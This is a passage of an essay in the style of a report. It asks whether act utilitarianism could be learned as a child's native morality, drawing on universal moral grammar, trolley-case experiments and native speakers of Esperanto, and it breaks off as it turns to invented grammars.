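# Can an explicitly stated moral theory be learned as a native morality?

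## What the question asks

People come to hold a morality in at least two ways. Almost everyone acquires one in childhood, through parents, other children, praise and scolding, without learning any theory. A small child will say sincerely that it was wrong of another child to hit her, long before she can give much of a reason. Some people later take up a morality that a philosopher has written down. For example, an adult reads Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), finds the argument convincing, and resolves to do whatever will produce the most well-being. Unlike the child, he can state a principle, but he formed his earlier moral judgments without it.

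The question is whether an invented moral system could ever be someone's native moral competence. A person's native moral competence is the largely unconscious moral knowledge that she picks up in ordinary childhood and judges by without consulting a theory. An invented moral system is a morality that identifiable authors wrote down before anyone lived by it. The main candidate is act utilitarianism, which an adult might adopt after reading Bentham.

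### Having a principle and stating one

The word "competence" comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky in the 1960s distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of the language, from her performance, what she manages to say and understand given her memory, attention and interest. Kürthy (2019), in *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, applies the distinction to moral judgment. Someone who goes deaf and mute in adult life loses the use of her language but presumably still knows it. Similarly, if an illiterate person does poorly on a test of moral sense that uses printed stories, her answers reflect her inability to read and don't show that she lacks a moral sense. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, calls the distinction crucial and complains that recent moral psychology sometimes overlooks it.

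In those examples poor performance hides a real competence, but the worry about converts to a theory is that they may perform well without being competent in it. A student who has learned the answers utilitarians give to the famous dilemmas can produce them all in an examination and still judge her flatmates by the morality she grew up with.

John Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) distinguishes operative from express principles. An operative principle actually produces a person's moral judgments, whether or not she can state it. An express principle is one that she states to describe, explain or justify those judgments. Mikhail took the terms from *The Elements of Morality, Including Polity* (1845), by the Cambridge philosopher William Whewell. Whewell compared his express principles to the axioms of geometry, and thought that a reader who accepted them could follow the rest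 of the system, no matter how he had come to accept them. He also thought that ordinary talk draws people towards operative principles, such as those of benevolence and justice, because in learning to use words like "gratitude" and "cruelty" they learn to admire gratitude and condemn cruelty.

Experiments show that people's moral verdicts can follow a principle that they don't cite when explaining those verdicts. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, examined three principles that guide people's verdicts: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. When subjects explained their verdicts, they generally appealed to the principles about action and contact, but not to the one about means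 and side effects. Citing a principle shows that it is available to conscious thought, but not that the person reasoned from it at the time. Psychologists speak of moral dumbfounding when a person judges firmly but can offer no principle in support. *Reasons or Rationalisations* illustrates this with defences such as "it's just wrong" and "because it's incest".

Most people cannot state their operative principles. A new convert has an express principle, but it is not yet operative, and the change by which it becomes so is called internalisation. The question has two parts, which are whether internalisation happens at all in someone who already has a morality, and whether a principle first set out in writing can be the first that a person has. Answering one part does not settle the other. An adult might, through practice, internalise a principle that no child would pick up unaided, particularly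 if, as believers in a universal moral grammar hold, an innate moral faculty limits the moralities that children can acquire. A child could also conceivably absorb from her parents a principle that no adult convert ever fully internalises.

By definition, an operative principle must produce a person's verdicts, which takes more than agreeing with them. Kürthy gives the example of a calculator that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. It may be multiplying each number by itself or computing (*a* − 1)(*a* + 1) + 1, and its answers can't show which, because the two formulas always agree. A person whose verdicts match a moral theory's on every case she meets might likewise reach them in another way, so the match is evidence, but not proof, that the theory is operative in her.

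### Act utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more total well-being. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, explains it as a ranking of worlds. Suppose an agent can perform any of the acts A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. Let W(Aᵢ) be the world that would result from Aᵢ, and let U(W) be the sum of the lifetime well-being of every creature in that world that is capable of having any. Then:

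Aᵢ is right if and only if U(W(Aᵢ)) ≥ U(W(Aⱼ)) for every available act Aⱼ.

If one world is best, the act that leads to it is obligatory and every other act is wrong. If several worlds tie for best, the agent may choose any act that leads to one of them, and every other act is wrong. The comparison covers only the acts open to her at that moment, so it is no objection that more good will always remain to be done tomorrow. Act utilitarians disagree about what well-being is, whether actual or foreseeable results count, and whether to maximise the total or the average. Rule utilitarians, their nearest rivals, assess an act by the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good.

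The sum includes the welfare of every creature that can fare well or badly, however distant in space or time, and nothing else. The theory gives no independent weight to whether an act broke a promise, was a crime, or betrayed a friend. Eggleston regards this exclusion of everything but welfare as arguably the most distinctive thing about the theory, and it also seems to be what makes the theory hard to learn. Nearly every child learns that hurting people is bad and helping them is good, so part of act utilitarianism is already native to nearly everybody. The unusual achievement would be to grow up giving no independent weight to anything else.

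W. D. Ross's example, which Eggleston quotes, shows how much this excludes. Someone can keep a promise to one person, which would produce 1,000 units of good for him, or break it and produce 1,001 units for somebody else, to whom she has promised nothing. The formula requires her to break the promise. Ross thought only a much greater disparity could justify doing so.

### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

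The formula is a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right. It need not also be a decision procedure, the method an agent actually uses to choose what to do. *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a comparison with golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers do not solve equations before they swing. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment. Mill and Sidgwick, the other two classic utilitarians, made similar disclaimers.

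Many utilitarians go further and advise against calculating. People who try it are slow, make mistakes, and tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour, so most of them would do better by utilitarian standards with some other method. Eggleston suggests that the best method for most people is probably a variant of common-sense morality in which they sincerely value honesty, promises and friendship for their own sakes and feel guilty at the prospect of setting them aside. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate, but sees a problem in prescribing the rules and then denying them any place in the criterion of right and wrong.

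Parents who took the advice seriously would bring up a child much like the neighbours' children, which is awkward for anyone looking for a native act utilitarian. The child would keep her promises because she had promised. She would act on the usual principles and, at most, hear about the theory later. Two-level theories explicitly endorse this separation between everyday principles and the theory behind them, but a child who has only the everyday principles has not acquired act utilitarianism in any interesting sense.

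The criterion, then, has to be native in her judgments about which acts are right, including other people's acts and her own past ones, about which she has nothing left to decide. Kürthy similarly distinguishes evaluating actions from using the evaluations to make a decision, and treats the two as different problems for psychology. A person who judged acts by the sum but chose her own by habit would still count as a native act utilitarian if this way of judging came first in her life and she did it without consulting the theory.

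### Two trolley cases

Philosophers and psychologists often use two short stories to compare moral theories with common opinion. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a stranger whose body would stop the trolley. If he pushes the stranger off, the stranger dies and the five live.

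Suppose that each of the six people at risk has the same amount of well-being still to come, *v*, and that there are no further effects on anybody. Acting preserves 5*v* and refraining preserves *v*, so acting is better by 4*v*. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the bystander must throw the switch in one and push in the other.

Most people accept the first act and reject the second. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected responses to a series of such dilemmas over the web. Their respondents' verdicts fitted the principle of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good but not to use the same harm as the means. Diverting the trolley kills the one person as a side effect, while pushing the stranger uses him as the means. Pushing also involves physical contact,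 so this pair of cases alone cannot show which difference matters. The pattern of verdicts varied little with gender, age, education or religion, at least among people who answer moral dilemmas online.

The table adds Ross's promise and a third killing case, Transplant, in which a doctor can secretly cut up one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. The common verdict on the promise is Ross's estimate of what people would think.

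| Act | By act utilitarianism | By common opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | Obligatory | Permissible |
| Pushing the stranger | Obligatory | Wrong |
| Cutting up the patient | Obligatory | Wrong |
| Breaking the promise for one extra unit of good | Obligatory | Wrong |

The switch case is nearly useless for detecting an act utilitarian, since people with ordinary morality also accept diverting the trolley. It becomes informative only if the researcher asks whether the bystander would do wrong by leaving the switch alone. The footbridge case distinguishes the two moralities better, although a person who minds killing less than others do would also approve of the push.

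Many professed utilitarians give a standard reply to Transplant, which is to accept the theory's verdict and explain that moral intuitions evolved for normal situations and shouldn't be trusted in one this strange. That may be a good reply, but only a convert to the theory would need it, since someone who had learned act utilitarianism as her first morality would have no contrary intuition to explain away.

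### Six working tests

Psychologists have no standard test of whether a person holds a moral theory natively. The six working tests below are this report's own, and nobody has validated them. Applied to act utilitarianism, they are:

1. She judges without consulting the theory. On hearing the footbridge story she thinks straight away that the bystander should push, much as other people think straight away that he should not, and she may be unable to say why.
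2. She extends the principle to new cases, including cases that no textbook discusses. A memorised list of verdicts would run out.
3. Her verdicts are stable under time pressure.
4. Her feelings and motives match her verdicts. She would feel guilty about leaving the five to die, and about keeping Ross's promise at the cost of one unit of good.
5. She has no earlier morality that gives contrary verdicts.
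6. Her children acquire the same morality from her by ordinary upbringing, through example, praise, blame and everyday talk, with no lessons in theory.

A late convert could in principle pass the first four. Extension to new cases is the easiest, because anyone with the formula and some patience can work out an answer. Passing it therefore means little unless the answer comes without deliberation.

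Testing people under time pressure can reveal more, but the results are harder to interpret. John Rawls, in a passage that Mahlmann quotes, confined "considered judgments" to those that people make under conditions favourable to the sense of justice, and time pressure is hardly such a condition. People also make arithmetic mistakes when hurried, so scattered moral mistakes under pressure would point to a limit on performance. But if a convert's mistakes all lean towards the verdicts of her childhood, she is probably still judging by the older principles whenever she lacks the time to correct her judgments.

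The test of feeling is the least secure of the four tests of competence. Kürthy notes that psychologists have not settled whether emotions are essential to generating moral judgments or belong to performance. If they belong to performance, a convert might shudder at the push and still have the principle. Eggleston's ideal agent fails this test because she is designed to feel pangs of guilt about broken promises.

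Only someone who had no morality before learning the theory can pass the fifth. A convert may internalise the theory so thoroughly that her old verdicts stop occurring to her, but she would still have relied on an earlier morality to learn it, because that was how she knew what "wrong" means and that other people count.

Transmission to children also requires a first native learner, the child. A convert can raise her on the theory, but the evidence is in the moral judgments she goes on to make. The distinction between criterion and decision procedure matters again here, because a small child mostly sees what her parents do. If they choose by rules about honesty and promises, as many utilitarians advise, she may well learn the rules and never encounter the total welfare that is meant to justify them.

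## Whether an innate moral faculty would rule some theories out

Some philosophers and psychologists think that children are born with a moral faculty, a part of the mind that develops a full set of moral principles from limited experience, much as a toddler's language faculty develops a grammar from overheard speech. This hypothesis, called universal moral grammar, holds that the faculty is specific to morality and that it shapes and limits the moralities children can acquire. If it is true, some written theories might be impossible to acquire in childhood, however good the arguments for them.

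### The analogy with language

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls suggested that describing people's sense of justice is like describing a native speaker's sense of grammar, and that the principles behind that sense of justice may go well beyond the ones people cite. Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* includes a close analysis of this passage, intended to show that Rawls modelled his theory on Chomsky's. Other philosophers took up the idea slowly: Gilbert Harman in 1977, Susan Dwyer in 1999, and Mikhail in 2000. In 2008, Hauser, Young and Cushman's *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* presented it as a programme of experiments.

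Hauser and colleagues use an example from language to show what an innate principle is supposed to do. English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this, yet the researchers say young children never make the mistake. The researchers attribute this to an innate principle that a sound as small as the contracted "is" needs another word after it. The principle makes the child's task easier because she never has to consider grammars that break it, but it also means that no human language can break it.

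Hauser and colleagues divide a speaker's knowledge of language into principles that are the same in every language, parameters that vary within a limited set of options, and elements that vary without such a limit. A moral ban on harming people as a means might belong to any of these three groups, and whether act utilitarianism can be learned as a native morality depends a good deal on which one.

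Mikhail adapts the term "I-morality" from Chomsky's "I-language". An I-language is the system of knowledge in an individual speaker's mind, as distinct from a language considered as something outside her, such as a public stock of sentences. A person's I-morality is the system of principles in her mind that produces her moral judgments. Native moral competence is an I-morality that she acquired in ordinary childhood. Anyone can learn act utilitarianism in the external sense by reading Bentham's book, but it is much less obvious that it could be a child's I-morality.

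### Two arguments for a moral grammar

Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, identifies two arguments as the foundations of Mikhail's model. The argument for moral grammar concerns adults. Spelled out in steps, it is:

1. Ordinary adults can judge a potentially infinite number and variety of acts, including many unlike anything they have met.
2. They have had experience of only a limited number of acts and situations.
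3. If they relied on a memorised list of verdicts, it would soon run out.
4. The best explanation of their judgments is that their minds contain rules which they apply to new cases, in other words a moral grammar.

The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is about children:

1. Children acquire a moral grammar quickly and easily.
2. The praise, blame and examples that they encounter are compatible with many different sets of rules.
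3. Adults cannot explicitly teach them rules that the adults are unable to state.
4. Children nevertheless arrive at much the same rules as one another.
5. The best explanation is that an innate programme, devoted to acquiring a morality, guides them there.

Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat either of them. Martin adds that the second depends on the first, because children must have a moral grammar before anyone can ask how they acquire it. But only the second implies any limit on what a child can learn. An act utilitarian can accept the first, because a convert who had fully internalised act utilitarianism would also carry rules in her head and apply them to new cases.

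### Battery as a means and as a side effect

Mikhail's account of the trolley verdicts is the most detailed attempt to say what the grammar contains. People's verdicts on the footbridge case seem to depend on the push being a battery (in law, harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented to it) and a means to an end, although people who tell the story don't usually describe the push in either way. According to Butterfill's reconstruction in the lecture slides *A Linguistic Analogy*, Mikhail reasons that because it takes a technical legal vocabulary to specify the harms that people intuitively grasp, their unreflective judgments must involve analysing acts by rules.

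In the first stage of the analysis, the mind applies conversion rules, which turn the story into a tree-like structural description of what the agent does, what results from it, and which parts are means, ends or side effects. In the second stage, it applies deontic rules, which cover what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, to that description. In the switch case, the bystander throws the switch to turn the trolley, and turns the trolley to save the five. The battery on the one man is on a side branch of the tree, since the rescue would work equally well if he were not there. In the footbridge case, the battery is on the main branch, between the bystander's movement and the rescue, because the stranger's body has to stop the trolley. Transplant has the same structure, with the surgeon's cutting as the battery.

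The deontic rules include prohibitions of homicide and battery, together with a version of the principle of double effect. Under that principle an agent may do something that a prohibition would otherwise forbid if she meets four conditions:

1. She does not directly intend the prohibited act itself.
2. She directly intends the good effects and not the bad ones.
3. The good effects outweigh the bad.
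4. She has no morally preferable alternative.

The third condition already compares good and bad results, so a child with this grammar would have no trouble thinking that five deaths are worse than one. To be a native act utilitarian, she would have to grow up without the first two conditions or the independent prohibitions to which they are exceptions. She would also have to regard the better result as obligatory, whereas the double-effect principle only permits the act that brings it about.

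The web survey by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues included two further cases that separate using a person as a means from touching him. In both, the bystander uses a switch to send the trolley round a loop that leads back to the five. In the first, a heavy man on the loop will stop the trolley, so his death is part of the means. In the second, a heavy object will stop it, and a man standing in front of the object will die. About 56 per cent of respondents thought diverting the trolley was permissible in the first case, and about 72 per cent in the second. The difference is in the direction Mikhail predicts, but it is much smaller than the difference between the original cases, where about 85 per cent accepted diverting the trolley and 12 per cent accepted the push. The distinction between means and side effects seems to affect people's judgments but not to explain them fully.

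The minorities in these figures also need explaining. Martin argues that Mikhail's grammar cannot account for broad patterns in people's judgments, including differences between men and women and partiality towards the young, relatives and members of one's own group. If so, either its defenders have put the wrong rules and concepts into the grammar, or a grammar is the wrong model of moral judgment. They can reply that some of the variation comes from performance, or from different settings of a parameter. The second reply creates a difficulty if it applies to the 12 per cent, because the faculty would then have produced some people who permit the push. Permitting one push does not make anyone an act utilitarian, but it would be surprising if every human morality forbade using a person's body as a means.

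The rules that Mikhail proposes look much more like Ross's morality than Bentham's. Schwind (2017) argues in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy* that Mikhail's results at least partly vindicate Ross, who thought that moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature moral agents. If Schwind is right, Ross's theory roughly describes the morality most people already have, which would make it far easier for a child to acquire than act utilitarianism.

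### The condition for learning a theory natively

The consequence for invented moral systems is easy to state formally. Let *E* be the set of childhoods that an ordinary child could have, and let *M* be the set of possible moralities, each understood as a system of operative principles. The faculty is then a function *f* from *E* to *M*, which takes a childhood *e* and gives the mature morality *f*(*e*). The condition is:

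A morality *m* is natively learnable if and only if there is some *e* in *E* such that *f*(*e*) = *m*.

The range of *f* is the set of natively learnable moralities. To claim that a child could not natively acquire act utilitarianism, *u*, is to claim that *u* is outside that range.

*M* contains systems of principles, not lists of verdicts, so a child who approved of the push out of indifference to strangers would not satisfy the condition for *u*. The condition also does not directly cover adult converts, who already have some *f*(*e*) and change it later.

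The condition does not presuppose a moral faculty either. Any theory of how children learn implies some function from childhoods to moralities, even a theory on which children learn right and wrong with the same abilities they use to learn everything else. Unlike their opponents, defenders of universal moral grammar think that specifically moral principles keep the range of this function fairly narrow.

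It matters that *E* contains only ordinary childhoods, because an injury can also change people's verdicts. In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman describe a study of six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that links emotion to decision-making, was damaged in adulthood. These patients were more likely than other people to endorse emotionally charged harms that maximised welfare, such as throwing the man off the bridge. They judged non-moral and impersonal cases normally, as well as emotional cases on which other people agreed. A human brain can therefore produce the utilitarian answer to the footbridge case without much apparent resistance. But the patients grew up with intact brains, so their answers are not evidence that any upbringing would have the same effect.

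Whether *u* lies in the range depends on the status of the ban on battery as a means:

| If the ban is | A child raised on act utilitarianism |
|---|---|
| A universal principle | Acquires the ban anyway, so *u* is out of range |
| A parameter | Could acquire *u* only if one of the settings removes the ban |
| Something she learns from those around her | Need not acquire the ban |

Every other rule to which act utilitarianism gives no independent weight would also have to be open to change. If only the ban on battery were open to change, a child might grow up approving of the push and still side with Ross about the promise. Because act utilitarianism has so few principles, a single universal principle that conflicted with it would be enough to exclude it.

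None of these authors concludes that act utilitarianism is unlearnable. Martin, a critic, says the analogy offers a framework for understanding innate limits on the development of moral systems, but does not apply it to act utilitarianism. Hauser, Young and Cushman would have good reason to be cautious, since they write in their reply to the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Ron Mallon that they cannot yet say whether the three principles they tested are part of the moral faculty or of the systems that feed information into it. They also discuss an evolved bias against sex with close relatives, which they describe as possibly a default setting that the local culture can modify to some extent. A default against harming people as a means would make act utilitarianism harder for parents to teach, but children could still learn it if upbringing could remove the default altogether.

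Rawls comes fairly close to this conclusion with a different argument. In the third part of *A Theory of Justice*, he argues that people come to care about principles of justice partly through reciprocity, by returning the concern that others show them. He also argues that the principle of utility requires some people to accept worse prospects for the sake of others' gains. He infers that a utilitarian society would have more trouble sustaining its members' sense of justice. His argument is about stability and does not rely on the idea that some moralities are unlearnable.

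### Starting again from axioms

Utilitarians were among the first to object to Rawls's comparison. In a 1973 review of the book, R. M. Hare accused him of a kind of subjectivism, because his method seemed to make the truth of a moral theory depend on whether he and his readers agreed. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Peter Singer raised the possibility that all our particular moral judgments come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that groups once needed to survive. In that case, he thought, it would be best to forget them and start again from the most nearly self-evident moral axioms we can find. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he was similarly suspicious of evolved reactions, including the common aversion to the push.

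Mikhail answers by distinguishing empirical from normative adequacy. A set of principles is empirically adequate if it correctly describes the moral sense that people have, and normatively adequate if people would be justified in living by it. According to Mikhail, Rawls used the linguistic analogy to address only empirical adequacy, and addressed normative adequacy through his argument from a social contract and through reflective equilibrium, his method of adjusting principles and judgments to one another until they fit. On this reading, Hare and Singer fault the analogy for not showing that moral principles are justified, which it was never meant to show.

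This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that Singer's proposal and universal moral grammar could both be correct. Suppose that every child acquires a ban on battery as a means to an end, and that the ban is a relic with no moral authority. Act utilitarianism could then be the true morality even though all its adherents were converts. This wouldn't contradict Singer, who never claimed that the axioms would come naturally. But he would have to give up the idea that the intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism are merely bad customs that a better upbringing could leave out.

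### Whether a theory can change intuitions

Singer's proposal also assumes that people can revise their moral judgments in light of a theory. Thomas Nagel based a separate objection on this possibility in *Rawls on Justice* (1973). He argued that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but that an act is not necessarily wrong because ordinary people agree in condemning it. A plausible ethical theory can therefore lead people to change their moral intuitions, whereas a theory of English has to fit speakers' intuitions and cannot correct them. Rawls had partly anticipated this. He allowed that people might revise their moral judgments after learning the principles behind them, and added that a linguistic theory might conceivably affect a person's sense of grammar too.

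Mikhail responds that native speakers' reactions are not decisive even about their own language, because these reactions reflect performance as well as competence. Butterfill's slides give the example "Many more people have been to Paris than I have", which many readers accept as a good sentence until they try to work out what it means. A linguist may set such a reaction aside, just as Rawls sets aside moral judgments that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain.

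That deals with Nagel's remark about native speakers, but not with his main contrast. A linguist who discounts a speaker's reaction is still judging it by the speaker's own competence. A utilitarian may grant that someone's moral competence worked perfectly in producing her verdict on the footbridge case, and still tell her that the verdict is wrong and she should abandon it. David Enoch, commenting on Mikhail's book in 2013, also stressed the differences between linguistics and moral philosophy.

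A reader who finishes Singer's work and now says that the bystander should push has acquired at least an express principle. Her old operative principles may still produce a contrary reaction, which she overrules, or the reaction may have disappeared. Nagel's observation is compatible with both. Only the disappearance of the reaction would show that a stated theory can alter an I-morality, and even then she would not be a native learner of the theory, because she would be an adult who began with a different I-morality.

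### What parents teach

Parents rarely explain grammar to a two-year-old, but they often tell her not to hit, snatch or lie. This weakens the comparison between moral and language learning, because the argument from poverty of the stimulus assumes that children are taught too little to explain what they learn. Hauser and colleagues conclude, however, that some principles behind moral judgments are unconscious and inaccessible, which suggests that children could not have learned them from explicit teaching. A parent who says "don't hit" is not explaining the difference between means and side effects, and most parents could not explain it if they tried.

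This reply works better for some principles than for others. Hauser and colleagues report in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy* that when roughly 300 subjects explained their verdicts in the experiments, they identified the relevant difference 80 per cent of the time for action and omission, 60 per cent for contact, and 30 per cent for means and side effects. Parents could teach a principle that most adults can state. So the reply has force for means and side effects but very little for action and omission, even though act utilitarianism conflicts with both principles.

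Even the figure of 30 per cent does not show that the principle is innate. A child might infer it from other people's moral judgments without ever hearing it stated. To rule that out, we would need to know what evidence she has and how well an ordinary learner could use it. Experiments in which people learn unfamiliar moral rules from examples test this more directly than asking adults to justify their judgments.

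### Explanations without a moral faculty

The philosophers Prinz and Kim Sterelny think that children acquire morality with general abilities. For Prinz, to judge something wrong is to have an emotional response to it. That response comes from a sentiment, which is a lasting disposition to feel, for example, guilt at one's own act and anger at someone else's. In his view, upbringing determines what the sentiments are about. Sterelny, in *Moral Nativism* (2010), puts more weight on the environment. He argues that adults surround children with examples, stories, corrections and rules, so a child with ordinary emotions and a good general capacity for learning gets far more help than proponents of the poverty argument suppose.

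Hauser, Young and Cushman respond to Prinz that something must trigger a feeling of wrongness. They point out that, on his view, a sentiment operates on some representation of what happened and produces a judgment, which is what they mean by the moral faculty. This is fair as an account of how adults judge, but it doesn't address most of the dispute, because Prinz can agree that adults have such a mechanism and still deny that any of its principles are innate.

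The evidence about emotion does not decide between them either. Butterfill notes that feelings of disgust sometimes have a small effect on moral intuitions, which counts against a strong version of the linguistic analogy in which emotions play no causal part. But people's judgments also follow legal distinctions they are unaware of, which is hard to explain if moral intuitions depend on feelings alone. Hauser and colleagues accept that emotion may shape what goes into the moral faculty, and cite the six patients in support.

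If emotion or the general understanding of action produces the aversion to the push, the absence of a moral faculty would not make act utilitarianism learnable. All children with ordinary emotions may come to recoil from pushing a man to his death, however they grow up. Or people may distinguish means from side effects when they understand actions of any sort, as Hauser and colleagues concede. Either possibility would narrow the range of *f* without any innate moral principle. Prinz's and Sterelny's accounts allow for more moralities than Mikhail's does, but act utilitarianism may not be among them.

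Prinz also doubts that there is a critical period after which acquiring a morality becomes much harder, or that learning a second moral system is like learning a second language. Hauser, Young and Cushman reply that nobody can settle this until psychologists have a much better description of what a native morality contains. People acquire a first language quickly and without being taught, and correction has relatively little effect, whereas a second language takes effort and teaching. They add that, surprisingly, no one has systematically compared how people acquire native and second moral systems.

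### A child raised on act utilitarianism

Suppose a couple bring up their daughter as an act utilitarian. They praise her when she does the most good she could have done, blame her when she does less, and judge other people's behaviour the same way in front of her. They do not treat promises or the difference between killing and letting die as important in themselves. When she is old enough, they tell her the footbridge story.

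If the ban on battery as a means is a universal principle, she will think that the bystander should not push. Her parents' disapproval will make little difference, just as correcting a toddler's grammar does. She may learn to give the answer they want and may come to believe it, but act utilitarianism will be her second morality. She should also make mistakes in applying it most often where someone uses a person as a means, even though nobody at home has ever drawn that distinction. If the ban is a parameter instead, her parents would have some influence, and she might still object to the push, but less than her friends do.

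Prinz and Sterelny would expect much more to depend on the parents. If her guilt and anger come to track total well-being, and her surroundings consistently support this, she could grow up thinking it obvious that the bystander should push. If she doesn't, they would look for the explanation in her upbringing and expect her mistakes to reflect the people around her. Perhaps her father winced as he told the story, or her parents kept their promises more carefully than their theory required.

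In an ordinary town both sides would expect the experiment to fail, because she would also have grandparents, teachers and friends, nearly all of whom would be horrified by the push. Failure would therefore be weak evidence for an innate faculty, and success would be much more informative. If even one child judged by total well-being from the beginning, without having to overrule a contrary morality, that would show that act utilitarianism lies within the range of *f* and that the ban on battery as a means is not universal. A failure would be stronger evidence if she persistently distinguished means from side effects even though nobody she knew had ever judged by that distinction, but it would be very hard to find her such acquaintances.

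## What happens when an invented language is learned natively

It would be hard to arrange for a child to grow up entirely among act utilitarians, but some parents have raised children in Esperanto, a language that one man invented. If children learn morality in anything like the way they learn grammar, as proponents of universal moral grammar suppose, Esperanto is the closest case we have to a written moral theory being learned natively.

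### Native speakers of Esperanto

L. L. Zamenhof published Esperanto in 1887. He took most of its vocabulary from European languages and gave it a very regular grammar. Gobbo (2025) notes in *Constraints on the Art and Craft of Constructing Languages* that people normally learn an invented language by studying its rules, but the children of some Esperantists pick up Esperanto at home.

Few children learn Esperanto as a native language. Fiedler and Brosch (2022), in *Esperanto as a family language and the phenomenon of Esperanto “native speakers”*, cite a count of 154 in nineteen countries in 1957. Corsetti, Pinto and Tolomeo (2004), in *Regularizing the regular*, put the number of native speakers at about 2,000, and Lindstedt (2006), in *Native Esperanto as a Test Case for Natural Language*, at about 1,000. In most of these families the father speaks Esperanto to the children. About two thirds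 of the children have parents of the same nationality, who presumably didn't need Esperanto to understand each other. Fiedler and Brosch think that such parents use it partly to pass on values. If so, they are rather like converts to a moral theory who want to raise their children on it.

A few families have spoken Esperanto for three or four generations, so children can inherit an invented system through ordinary upbringing. But about half of native Esperanto speakers give the language up when they are old enough to choose, usually in adolescence. All native Esperanto speakers have at least one other native language. The equivalent for morality would be a child who learned act utilitarianism from her father and common morality from everyone else, both from birth.

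### What the children changed

For *Nativization Processes in L1 Esperanto*, Bergen (2001) recorded eight native speakers, aged six to fourteen, at a children's congress in France. The children had six other native languages among them. Each child talked with him in Esperanto for about fifteen minutes and told stories from pictures. He compared their speech with standard Esperanto grammar and with recordings of adults who had learned the language later, including one child's mother.

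| Feature | Standard Esperanto | The eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Ending *-n* on direct objects | Required | Present in about half the places that require it |
| Compound tenses, such as "was building" | A full set | None in two hours of speech |
| Word order | Free | Nearly always subject, verb, object |
| Stress | On the second-last syllable | Variable, especially in longer words |
| Short words and endings | Pronounced in full | Sometimes shortened or dropped |

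The most interesting of these changes is the loss of *-n*, which marks the object. *La knabino puŝis la hundon* means that the girl pushed the dog, and *la knabinon puŝis la hundo* means that the dog pushed the girl, although the nouns come in the same order. A speaker who always puts the subject first can drop the ending and still be understood. The French-speaking child used it only in the fixed greeting *saluton*, although her mother made just two mistakes with it in fifteen minutes. The Slovak and Russian speakers, whose other languages mark objects in a similar way, came closest to the standard. But the Croatian and Swiss German speakers often left it out, even though their other languages also mark objects. Bergen concluded that a more general cause led the children to drop it, and that their other languages at most slowed the process.

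Lindstedt doubts that any of the changes came from native learning itself. Fluent adult learners also shorten words. Compound tenses occur mainly in writing, and no child is schooled in Esperanto. Lindstedt's own three children almost never omitted *-n* once they were past two-word sentences, and they corrected adults who did. The French child's mother told him that at the time of the recordings her child rarely spoke Esperanto, and did so reluctantly, so the missing endings may show only that the child had not finished learning the language.

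An example from Lindstedt's own family shows how easily an observer can mistake borrowing for something innate. At three, his eldest daughter said the Esperanto for "It isn't nothing" when she meant "It is nothing". Neither standard Esperanto nor Finnish, her other language, has this double negative, but creoles (languages that grow out of makeshift contact languages when children learn them natively) often do. Some linguists therefore thought she had changed Esperanto the way native learners change a makeshift language. Lindstedt eventually traced the pattern to Finnish, which requires special forms of words like "anything" after a negative verb. He had not heard the double negative from Esperanto-speaking children whose other languages had nothing similar.

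Lindstedt's argument seems stronger, since eight children with six other languages are too few to separate the possible causes. But his explanation of why the children changed so little is less encouraging for a moral theorist. Zamenhof's sixteen rules of grammar do not mention word order. People learned it from his texts and from one another. Lindstedt suggests that in doing so, adult speakers had already fitted Esperanto to whatever a natural language requires before any child learned it, so these children received a language that decades of use had completed.

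### Children who make a system more regular

Native learners sometimes change a system by making it more consistent. When Nicaragua brought deaf children together in new schools from the late 1970s, the pupils had no common language. The first pupils developed a rough system of signs, and younger children who learned it from them made it more regular. Lindstedt thinks Bergen was trying to build a similar case for Esperanto. But most Esperanto-speaking parents have studied a grammar that is already regular, so their children have much less to regularize than the Nicaraguan children did.

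Children make even an invented language more regular. Corsetti and colleagues read parents' records of five Esperanto-speaking children between the ages of one and five. In Esperanto, the prefix *mal-* turns a word into its opposite, so *bona* is "good" and *malbona* is "bad". Adults use the prefix only where custom allows, but the children used it everywhere. When the rain stopped, they said that it "un-rained". When a boy who had been lying between two cushions moved, the child describing him said *malsandviĉiĝis*, meaning that he had stopped being a sandwich. The grammar permits all these words, but the children could not have heard them from adults. Corsetti and colleagues take this as evidence that children rebuild what they hear, but not as proof of an innate language faculty.

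Utilitarian parents who talk about the greatest total good but live by everyday rules would give their child inconsistent input, more like early Nicaraguan signing than Esperanto. The child might well form a consistent morality from it, but not necessarily Bentham's.

### Grammars unlike any human language

Esperanto resembles the languages from which Zamenhof built it, so it cannot show what happens when people learn an invented language that breaks the usual patterns of human language. Some linguists have tested this by inventing grammars that they believe no human language could have.

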